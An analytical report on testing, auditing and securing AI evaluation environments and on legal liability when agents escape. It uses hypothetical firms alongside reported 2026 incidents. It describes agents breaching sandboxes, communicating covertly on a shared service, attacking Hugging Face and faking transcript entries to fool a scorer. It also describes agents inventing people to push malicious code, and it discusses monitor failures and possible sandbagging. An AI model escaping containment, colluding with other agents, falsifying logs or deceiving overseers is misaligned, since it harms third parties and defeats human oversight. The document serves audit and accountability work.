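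Even a good team can't imitate every attacker. Five people working for a month may show that an SL3 insider can breach the environment, but if they fail, that is very little evidence that it would withstand a state that can work for years.

### Acceptance that expires

The acceptance record should list the configuration the testers examined, what they tried, what failed, which known weaknesses remain and who agreed to accept them. It should also list the changes that invalidate it, such as a new software service, a firmware update, a different supplier or a more capable model, since any of these could make the old result irrelevant.

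OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several changes over days or weeks, none of which seems to affect security. A rule that requires retesting only after "security changes" would miss these gaps. Birch could automate the basic path checks, run them every night and before every test, and reserve the expensive human exercises for larger changes.

The environment should be tested again for a more capable model, even if the network hasn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access during its cyber tests. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

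### Logs that the watched cannot alter

Administrators can often edit the logs on the machines they run, and so can an agent that has taken control of a machine. Alder should immediately copy log entries to a separate system that nobody on the test team administers. If Cedar runs the environment, Alder can keep that copy. OpenAI has recommended write-once storage for agents' transcripts, the records of what the agents thought and did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

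Write-once storage prevents later changes to an entry, but it doesn't stop a false entry from being written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. In roughly 7% of them, agents had faked some entries, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

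OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of faked entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. One possible explanation is that the stored logs were unaltered and accurately recorded false output from machines the agents controlled.

In that case, Alder needs a second record from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the network equipment at the boundary. If the transcript shows a harmless command while the network log shows a connection to an outside address, investigators know one of the records is wrong.

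### How OpenAI missed the breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

In May, during earlier training runs, agents started leaving notes for each other in the shared software service. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders found that agents in a cyber evaluation were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

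The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and responders then found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had identified, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents soon found other flaws and set up a new message board.

According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them, all supposedly isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's next alarm, on 19 July, was about activity in its own systems, and OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion the following day.

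Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The alarm of 27 June is the most instructive, because better detection alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. The monitoring worked and responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn of the message board or understand its importance, even after the crash in July.

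OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alarm to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless research, but that seems justified when a wrong decision to continue can harm another company.

OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the company built the system after studying the same incident. A live case in September is more convincing. The monitor did not stop a model in training from reaching the internet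 through a misconfiguration, but it flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alarm three minutes later.

### Testing the walls between agents

How strong an attacker the outer wall must stop depends on whether the agents can work together. Suppose Cedar runs 1,000 agents and designs its outer wall to stop any one of them. If the agents can exchange messages, they can divide the work of breaching the wall and share every discovery. Cedar's test of the wall may have been sound for a single agent, but 1,000 agents working together are a much stronger attacker.

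METR thinks the agents that collaborated at OpenAI reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

Cedar should therefore test isolation between agents separately. It can place a harmless marker in one sandbox and check whether the marker appears in any other. Any service where one agent can write and another can read is a potential storage channel, in Lampson's terms, even if its designers intended it only for downloading software. The test must also cover material left behind by earlier runs, because agents in a later run at OpenAI used such material to regain administrator access.

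The choice of tasks can make such a test too easy to pass. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer. A containment test that uses short, solvable tasks could therefore find no problems even if they would appear in the real evaluation. Cedar should include some impossible tasks and let the agents work on them for as long as they would in normal use.

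OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes red teams made up of the company's strongest models, which continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. The company also no longer allows live internet access during frontier training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, groups the red teams' findings into escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks.

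Models can test far more combinations than people can, and they resemble the attacker that the environment has to contain. But a model might perform below its ability, or miss the same flaws as the people and tools that built the boundary. Human testers are still needed, particularly for rooms, drives and staff, which a model can't test from inside a sandbox.

### What the UK institute's test measured

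AISI's incident provides a different kind of evidence from OpenAI's, though the two look similar. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two practice networks, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

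In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to succeeding.

No agent broke through a boundary here, because AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox protecting its other systems. The test therefore measured how agents behave when they have access, and it provides almost no evidence of how well a sealed environment would withstand an attack.

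GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Cedar therefore can't count on good behaviour to prevent harm if a boundary accidentally opens. But 21% isn't a general rate for the model. In several runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and much of the activity belonged to one connected effort. Agents also reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

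AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it happened, and is now adding it along with tighter network controls. An open test needs these measures even more than a sealed one, because monitoring has to partly make up for the lack of isolation.

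### What a clean test proves

Suppose a test team makes *n* attempts to breach an environment and all of them fail. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the breach rate could still be as high as 1%. The last column of the table shows what each upper bound would mean if Cedar then ran 10,000 agents.

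| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Expected breaches in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The first row resembles what happened at OpenAI. After the service was rebuilt on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but so few failures were only weak evidence that it was secure. About 35 hours later, another attempt succeeded.

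Cedar would need about three clean trials for every planned run to show with 95% confidence that it should expect no more than one breach across those runs. This is rarely practical for large evaluations. Cedar's monitoring also has to catch breaches during the trials. If it catches only half, then after 300 apparently clean trials the breach rate could be as high as about 2%, rather than 1%, at the same confidence. Cedar can estimate how many breaches it misses by staging harmless ones without telling the people who monitor the system.

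Watching agents is an especially inefficient way to look for an open connection. In the Irregular incidents, Anthropic's models entered real systems in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, there is about a 99% chance that 300 runs would include no intrusion.

Insiders make the calculation even less reliable because they can choose when to act. Suppose a maintenance connection is open for ten minutes a week, or about 0.1% of the time. If testers try it at 300 random moments, they have roughly a 74% chance of finding it closed every time. An engineer who knows the maintenance schedule can try it while it is open and is almost certain to get through on the first attempt.

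Clean trials therefore work best as evidence about accidents and about agents that behave much as they did in the test. Alder needs other evidence against someone who looks for the weakest moment, because it must have reasons to believe that no such moment exists. For example, the absence of a cable is better evidence than any number of failed attempts to use one that is present.

### What an independent auditor would examine

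An auditor should start by comparing the working environment with Alder's written specification and Birch's list of paths. The auditor should then choose several recent changes from the company's records and ask for the tests that followed each one. If the company chose the examples, it could pick only changes that it had tested properly.

The auditor also needs to see failed tests, accepted exceptions, and alarms that staff dismissed. An auditor would have learned more from OpenAI's alarm of 27 June than from a month without alarms. The auditor should also make a few unannounced attempts to connect to an outside address or move a dummy file, and check whether these attempts appear in the separate logs.

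After an incident, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people or colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants them to look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the planned fixes would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

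Its own work at OpenAI was much narrower. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it isn't an audit of the environment.

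METR's experience also shows why an auditor needs to choose the evidence it reviews. The team first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It didn't receive a set covering the vast majority of the relevant activity until its third visit. The team had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it couldn't rule out deliberately misleading analysis from the model. An auditor of a containment environment should use another developer's model where possible and check important findings by hand.

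### Safety cases before training continues

Test results, inspections and logs are more useful when someone explains what they show together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

A safety case for Cedar's range might claim that no agent can contact an outside machine during a week of testing. To support this, Cedar would have to show that it has found every path to an outside machine, closed each one, isolated the agents from each other and can stop a run quickly if it has made a mistake. Setting out these steps makes it clear that the first is the weakest, because testing the paths Cedar has found can't prove that there are no others.

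In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but it calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The paper also recommends using models saved partway through frontier training runs to attack the sandboxes and surrounding infrastructure, and red-teaming every service a model could interact with during training. Live monitoring would automatically pause a run if it detected a serious problem.

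The proposal makes a company justify continuing, which is clearly better than letting it continue until someone justifies a stop. The Indian Express points out that the proposal covers reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now. That condition matters because a company that writes the safety case, judges it and loses money if the case is rejected has a strong reason to accept a weak argument. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board may review these decisions, which helps, but neither is an outside auditor. An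 independent reviewer should at least be able to reject a case or disclose that the company went ahead despite an objection.

### A common standard for data centres

Auditors also need a common standard, or each will apply a different test. On 22 and 23 July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed its breach, NIST held a workshop on securing AI data centres. The programme from NIST (2026) lists a talk on a security standard framework by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with talks on RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft. Another speaker presented the intelligence agencies' building rules, adapted for AI data centres.

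Since the workshop, RAND has published its SL3 controls, and NIST and two US security agencies have issued voluntary practices for containing agents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

These efforts could still produce several overlapping standards. RAND's controls look the most usable for an audit now, because they are written for a defined attacker and are specific enough to check. They focus on weight theft, however, so an auditor of a test range would have to add tests for isolation between agents and protection of outsiders. A standards body run by developers could write those tests quickly, since its members have seen the failures, but it shouldn't be the only certifier.

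### How much to keep secret

A test report that lists all of an environment's paths and weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep these reports confidential, and every auditor who reads one could leak it.

But secrecy also hides poor work. In California, one adviser reviews the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers send to the state, according to Transformer. An earlier version of the state's law would have made the summaries public, but companies opposed it.

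Voluntary access has limits too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but it is much better than unexplained gaps. METR also admitted that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and for the law to require this if companies refuse.

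The case for such a requirement is strong after a serious breach, when the company has the most to hide and outsiders may already have been harmed. For routine audits, Alder could give a vetted auditor full access on its premises and keep the technical report there. The auditor would publish which attacker the tests assumed, when they took place, how many breaches they found, how long detection took and whether any serious weakness remained open. This information wouldn't show an attacker how to break in. The details of a flaw can stay secret until it is fixed, but the company should disclose that the environment failed.

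## Who is liable when containment fails

After a breach, the acceptance record, the logs and the dismissed alarms become evidence about who should pay. No court appears to have decided who is liable when an AI agent escapes a test environment, so lawyers have to argue from older cases, many of them about events such as detainees escaping or reservoirs bursting.

Suppose Alder has its newest model tested on Cedar's range with the model's safeguards off. Cedar has left an internet connection open by mistake, much as happened at Irregular, and Alder has told the model that there is none. The model enters the servers of Elm, a small software company that has never dealt with either firm. Elm can sue Alder, Cedar or both, and those two firms can then sue each other.

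The main authorities come from England and the United States. Courts in one country may find the other's decisions persuasive but don't have to follow them. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, binds nobody until a court adopts the rule in question.

### What the victim has to prove

Elm's most obvious claim is negligence, which has four parts:

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause this kind of harm to someone in Elm's position.
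- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
- Loss: Elm suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates.

The open connection makes breach and causation fairly easy to show against Cedar. Duty and loss are harder.

### The victim against the developer

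Alder might argue that it never touched Elm's servers and that the agent chose to attack them. *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is the best-known answer to a similar argument. Three officers were supervising seven boys from a borstal (a detention centre for young offenders) on an island in Poole Harbour. The officers went to bed, and the boys took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the boys had acted deliberately, because the officers were in charge of the boys and could foresee that they would take a boat to escape.

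Alder also controls something it knows may cause harm. Its position is arguably worse than the Home Office's, because the boys were legally responsible for their own acts and a model isn't. A court could treat the agent as Alder's tool. California already bars one version of Alder's argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has, since January 2026, prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Alder could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

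*Dorset Yacht* gives less guidance on who can sue. Lord Diplock limited the duty to people whose property was near the place of detention and likely to be taken or damaged during the escape. That limit would exclude few claimants on the internet, where every server is about equally near. A court might instead ask which victims were likely targets. A company that shares its name with the fictional target would qualify, and so perhaps would a site likely to host the test's answers. It is harder to say whether the 15 systems that installed the malicious program in one of the Irregular incidents would qualify. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, the model didn't reach those systems or have information about them, because they fetched the program themselves in the ordinary course of their work. Still, anyone who publishes malicious software can foresee that somebody will install it.

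Elm can point out that Alder carelessly gave the model a false statement about the network without ever checking it, and that Alder chose to remove the safeguards. Lee and Ramsden (2026), in *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment*, describe running a model with its safety controls off and weak isolation as the opposite of how a careful business should run a production tool. The comparison is limited because a test of dangerous abilities has to remove some safeguards. But removing them makes the isolation more important, so a reasonable developer would check it more carefully.

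Alder may also be liable for Cedar's negligence. A company that hires an independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's negligence. But section 416 of the Restatement makes an exception for work that carries a "peculiar risk" unless someone takes special precautions, and section 427 makes one for work with a special danger that the hirer knows about. Under section 416, the hirer remains liable even if the contract required the contractor to take the precautions. Running an agent that is trying to break into computers seems to fit both descriptions. However, both sections cover only physical harm to people, land or objects, which may not include Elm's loss. English courts have a similar exception but confine it to exceptionally dangerous work, as the Court of Appeal stressed in *Biffa Waste v Maschinenfabrik* (2008).

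### The victim against the vendor and the builder

Cedar configured the network and could have closed the connection, so Elm's claim against it is more direct. Cedar can't escape liability by showing that Alder was careless too, since an injury can have more than one legal cause. If Elm protected its database with an easily guessed password, as one of the victims of Google's model apparently did, a court would probably reduce Elm's damages to account for its share of the fault.

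If Birch built the range and left the connection in place, it might rely on the accepted-work rule, under which a builder was not liable to third parties for careless work once the owner had accepted it. The rule came from the idea that a contractor owed a duty of care only to the other party to its contract. US courts began to abandon that idea for manufacturers after *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), and most states have since abandoned it for builders too, including Indiana in *Peters v Forster* (2004).

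California still applies a version of the rule to defects that the owner could have found by a reasonable inspection. The rule doesn't cover hidden defects, so it would be little help to a builder who concealed a cable in a wall. But it could matter a great deal for a remote-support connection that was on the plans. If Alder's acceptance record lists that connection as a known weakness, Birch can argue that Alder took over responsibility for it. The record that helps Alder's engineers avoid confusion may therefore also move liability from Birch to Alder.

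### How courts decide what is careless

If Cedar argues that no other vendor tests every route to the internet before each run, a court can treat that common practice as evidence of reasonable care but still decide that the practice is not good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, on which their crews could have heard the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

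Hand later suggested how to decide this. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident times the loss:

B < P × L

Most precautions make an accident less likely but don't rule it out, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it avoids. The table compares the two for one evaluation on Cedar's range, using invented figures.

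| Precaution | Cost (B) | Fall in the chance of a breach | Loss if a breach happens (L) | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reach an outside address from every machine | $2,000 | From 0.5% to 0.1% | $2 million | $8,000 | Yes |
| Have a person watch every run live | $15,000 | From 0.1% to 0.05% | $2 million | $1,000 | No |
| The same, for an agent that could disable a hospital network | $15,000 | From 0.1% to 0.05% | $200 million | $100,000 | Yes |

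The network check costs so little that it is worth doing even under quite pessimistic assumptions. Whether live monitoring is worth its cost depends almost entirely on how bad the worst breach could be, which the two sides' experts would dispute. Hand conceded in *Moisan v Loftus* (1949) that the formula applies a quantitative test to things that people can't really measure. The formula is best used to structure the argument, and a court wouldn't expect an exact answer.

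A court could treat security standards such as RAND's SL3 controls, the US agencies' voluntary practices for agents and Anthropic's conditions for outside testers as evidence that a precaution was known and affordable. Cedar would need a good explanation for ignoring all three. Following them would give it a strong defence, but not a complete one, because of *The T.J. Hooper*. Cedar's own written rules would also be evidence. If they required a network check before each run and Cedar skipped it, the rule would show that Cedar thought the check worthwhile.

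The court would judge Cedar by what people knew at the time of the test. A vendor sued over a test run in early 2026 could argue that nobody had yet seen an agent leave a range and attack a third party. That defense is much weaker for later tests. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

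How the agent got out also matters. *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* (Lee and Ramsden, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown software flaw, with Anthropic's, which used a connection left open by mistake. It adds that the harm looks identical to the victim. However, the victim's chances of winning a negligence claim may be quite different in the two cases. Cedar would have little defense for leaving a connection open, but it could argue that no reasonable test would have found an unknown flaw. That argument would be weaker for OpenAI, because its staff had seen agents misuse the same internal service weeks before the attack.

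### Losses that negligence law may not cover

Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £768 for metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not £1,767 for other work it had been unable to start. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court similarly did not allow local businesses to claim in negligence for income they lost after a leak drove thousands of people from their homes.

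Suppose Elm lost $500,000, divided as follows. The figures are again invented.

| Elm's loss | Amount | Likely treatment in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring files that the agent altered | $40,000 | Recoverable if the court regards altered data as damaged property |
| Investigating the intrusion and replacing passwords | $160,000 | Uncertain, and weaker if the agent altered nothing |
| Sales lost while the service was offline | $300,000 | Recoverable only if they follow from damage to property |

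Courts have disagreed about whether altered data count as damaged property. If the agent only copied data, Elm would have no files to restore, and the remaining $460,000 might all be pure economic loss. Covert breaches are especially likely to have this result because an intruder trying to avoid detection tends to leave files unchanged. Some courts make exceptions where the parties have a special relationship, but Elm has no relationship with Alder or Cedar.

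The rule also affects a company's financial incentive to take care. In the earlier table, the network check costs $2,000 and avoids $8,000 of expected loss. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses, the check would save the company $800 in expected damages. A company that cared only about lawsuits would skip the check, although a court would call that careless.

Elm may do better under a computer-crime statute. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act lets a system's owner recover what it reasonably spent checking whether an intruder altered anything, which would cover much of Elm's $160,000. But the intruder must have acted "knowingly", and nobody at Alder or Cedar knew. Elm could argue that the agent knew, since Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised at some point in each run that its target was real. It is unsettled whether a court would treat a model's recognition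 as its developer's knowledge. The California rule against blaming an autonomous AI doesn't clearly answer this, because it removes a defence but doesn't establish that the developer knew.

### Finding and proving the breach

Elm also has to discover that it has a claim. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the victims at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's first three incidents did not identify the source of the activity themselves, and that the party responsible held the main records in both cases. An agent can work through someone else's account. OpenAI found that its agents had compromised four accounts on four public services during the Hugging Face incident and used one as a relay. Elm might therefore be able to use its own logs to trace the activity only as far as another victim.

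Once Elm sues, a court can order Alder and Cedar to hand over any records they kept. Elm may also rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that normally happens only when someone is careless. The rule usually requires that one defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, but Alder controlled the model and Cedar controlled the network. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), California's Supreme Court relaxed that requirement for a patient injured while unconscious, and required all the staff who had treated him to explain their conduct. Elm also couldn't see what happened, but later courts have applied *Ybarra* narrowly. The inference of carelessness would also be weaker if the agent might have used an unknown flaw.

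Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their contracts entitle them to notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment. This advice helps customers of Alder or Cedar, but Elm has no contract with either company, so it depends on their honesty or on a law that requires them to notify it.

### The developer against the vendor

Alder's claim against Cedar depends mostly on their contract. If Cedar promised that no machine in the range could reach an outside address, the open connection breaks that promise, however careful Cedar was. If Cedar promised only reasonable care, or if the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access, Alder has to prove more than the open connection. Cedar would reply that Alder's prompt was wrong and that Alder never asked for evidence that the range was isolated.

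Contracts also commonly cap what one party can recover from the other, often at a year's fees. Many include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims, such as a lawsuit by someone outside the contract. Neither term binds Elm, which didn't agree to them.

Suppose a court awards Elm $200,000 and finds Alder 30% responsible and Cedar 70%. In California and in England, Elm can generally collect the full amount of such a financial loss from either company. If it collects from Alder, Alder can ask Cedar for $140,000. But if the contract caps Cedar's liability at $50,000, Alder ends up paying $150,000, or 75% of the award. Alder could avoid this by excluding outsiders' claims from the cap.

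An unlimited indemnity from a vendor with few assets is worth to Alder roughly what the vendor's insurance will pay, and the policy may exclude intrusions carried out by the insured's own systems. Cedar may reasonably want an indemnity from Alder too, since Alder removed the safeguards and knows the model better. If that indemnity is meant to cover Cedar's own negligence, the wording should be explicit, because courts tend to read vague wording against a party seeking payment for its own negligence. One fair arrangement would have each company indemnify the other for failures in its own tasks and carry insurance that matches the indemnity.

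### An employee who opened the path on purpose

In a variation of this case, one of Cedar's engineers opened the connection to help an outsider use the agent against Elm. The engineer is liable to Elm but probably can't pay.

An employer can be vicariously liable, meaning liable without any fault of its own, for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor had legitimate access to payroll data because his job was to pass it to the company's outside auditors. He published the details of almost 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because although the job had given him the opportunity, he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

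Cedar could make the same argument about an engineer who sold access to a criminal. The argument would fail for an engineer who opened the connection because a test was running late and the agent needed a tool from the internet. That engineer also broke the rules on purpose, but did so to get Cedar's work done. Courts in many US states draw a similar line, though some ask more broadly whether the employer's business created the risk. Whether Elm gets paid may therefore depend on the engineer's motive, even though the network logs look the same in both cases.

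Elm can avoid *Morrison* by suing Cedar for its own carelessness in letting one engineer open the boundary alone and unnoticed. Cedar would answer that the engineer's crime, not its own weak controls, was the real cause. Under section 449 of the Restatement, a third person's act, even a crime, doesn't free the defendant from liability if the chance of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent. The engineer's crime therefore wouldn't protect Cedar if its controls were negligent because they left it open to such a breach.

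How well this works depends on what the boundary was for. A range built to SL3 is supposed to resist insiders, so an insider's crime is the risk that two-person control should have reduced. English law may be less favourable to Elm. Lord Reid thought in *Dorset Yacht* that the third party's act had to be very likely, and sabotage by a particular engineer rarely is. Morrisons won on causation at trial because the judge found that none of its own failings had caused the leak. Elm would need to identify a specific precaution that would have stopped the engineer.

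The documents in which Cedar decided which attacker to defend against could be decisive. If they list a dishonest engineer as a threat, Cedar can't easily argue that the engineer's act was unforeseeable. Writing less down, as some lawyers might therefore advise, would probably be a mistake, because public standards already name insiders as a threat and a company that never considered them looks more careless.

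Alder is less likely to be liable to Elm when a contractor's employee commits a crime for private reasons, because the crime is less closely connected to the danger Alder hired Cedar to manage. Alder could still be liable if it ignored warning signs in its own records, such as requests that matched none of the tests it had ordered. Alder would also try to recover more from Cedar than the cap allows. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code bars contracts that excuse a party from liability for its own wilful injury to others, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025) that this applies to liability caps as well. But it isn't clear that the engineer's intent counts as Cedar's own, so the cap might still apply. A contract could settle this by removing the cap for deliberate acts by either company's staff.

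### Lawsuits after the 2026 breaches

None of the companies whose systems the agents entered appears to have sued. A nonprofit and state governments have brought the cases so far, mostly on claims other than negligence. As of November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on liability, and no settlement appears to be public.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face is not a party and that LASST does not seek damages. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI, including its agents, from entering computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

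LASST has to show that it was harmed itself. It says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), so the theory is plausible. OpenAI could reply that LASST already educates the public about AI as part of its normal work.

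The claim relies on California's computer-crime statute, so LASST must also show that the access was made "knowingly". LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The alarms that OpenAI's responders dismissed in June may be the best evidence of knowledge or willful blindness. But the responders may equally have misunderstood what they saw, which would be carelessness rather than knowledge.

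California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state as saying that its subpoenas produced little beyond public material and redacted messages.

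California accuses OpenAI of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state believes the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A nuisance claim fits a danger spread thinly over everyone with an internet connection, because the state needn't prove any one victim's losses. OpenAI may answer that a nuisance has usually meant something more local and lasting, such as a polluted river.

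The state wants injunctions, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately. The injunction and the loss of profits probably matter more to OpenAI. The company replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

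Florida has used the breaches as evidence in a separate lawsuit, which it filed in June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that the request cites the Hugging Face attack and an intrusion into an Australian government health system as signs that the company can't regulate itself.

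### Strict liability for dangerous things that escape

Under strict liability, Elm would not have to show that anyone was careless. In the classic case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. The contractors had been careless and the owner had not, but he was still liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do mischief if it escaped. In a containment failure, Alder would be in the position of the mill owner and Birch in that of the contractors.

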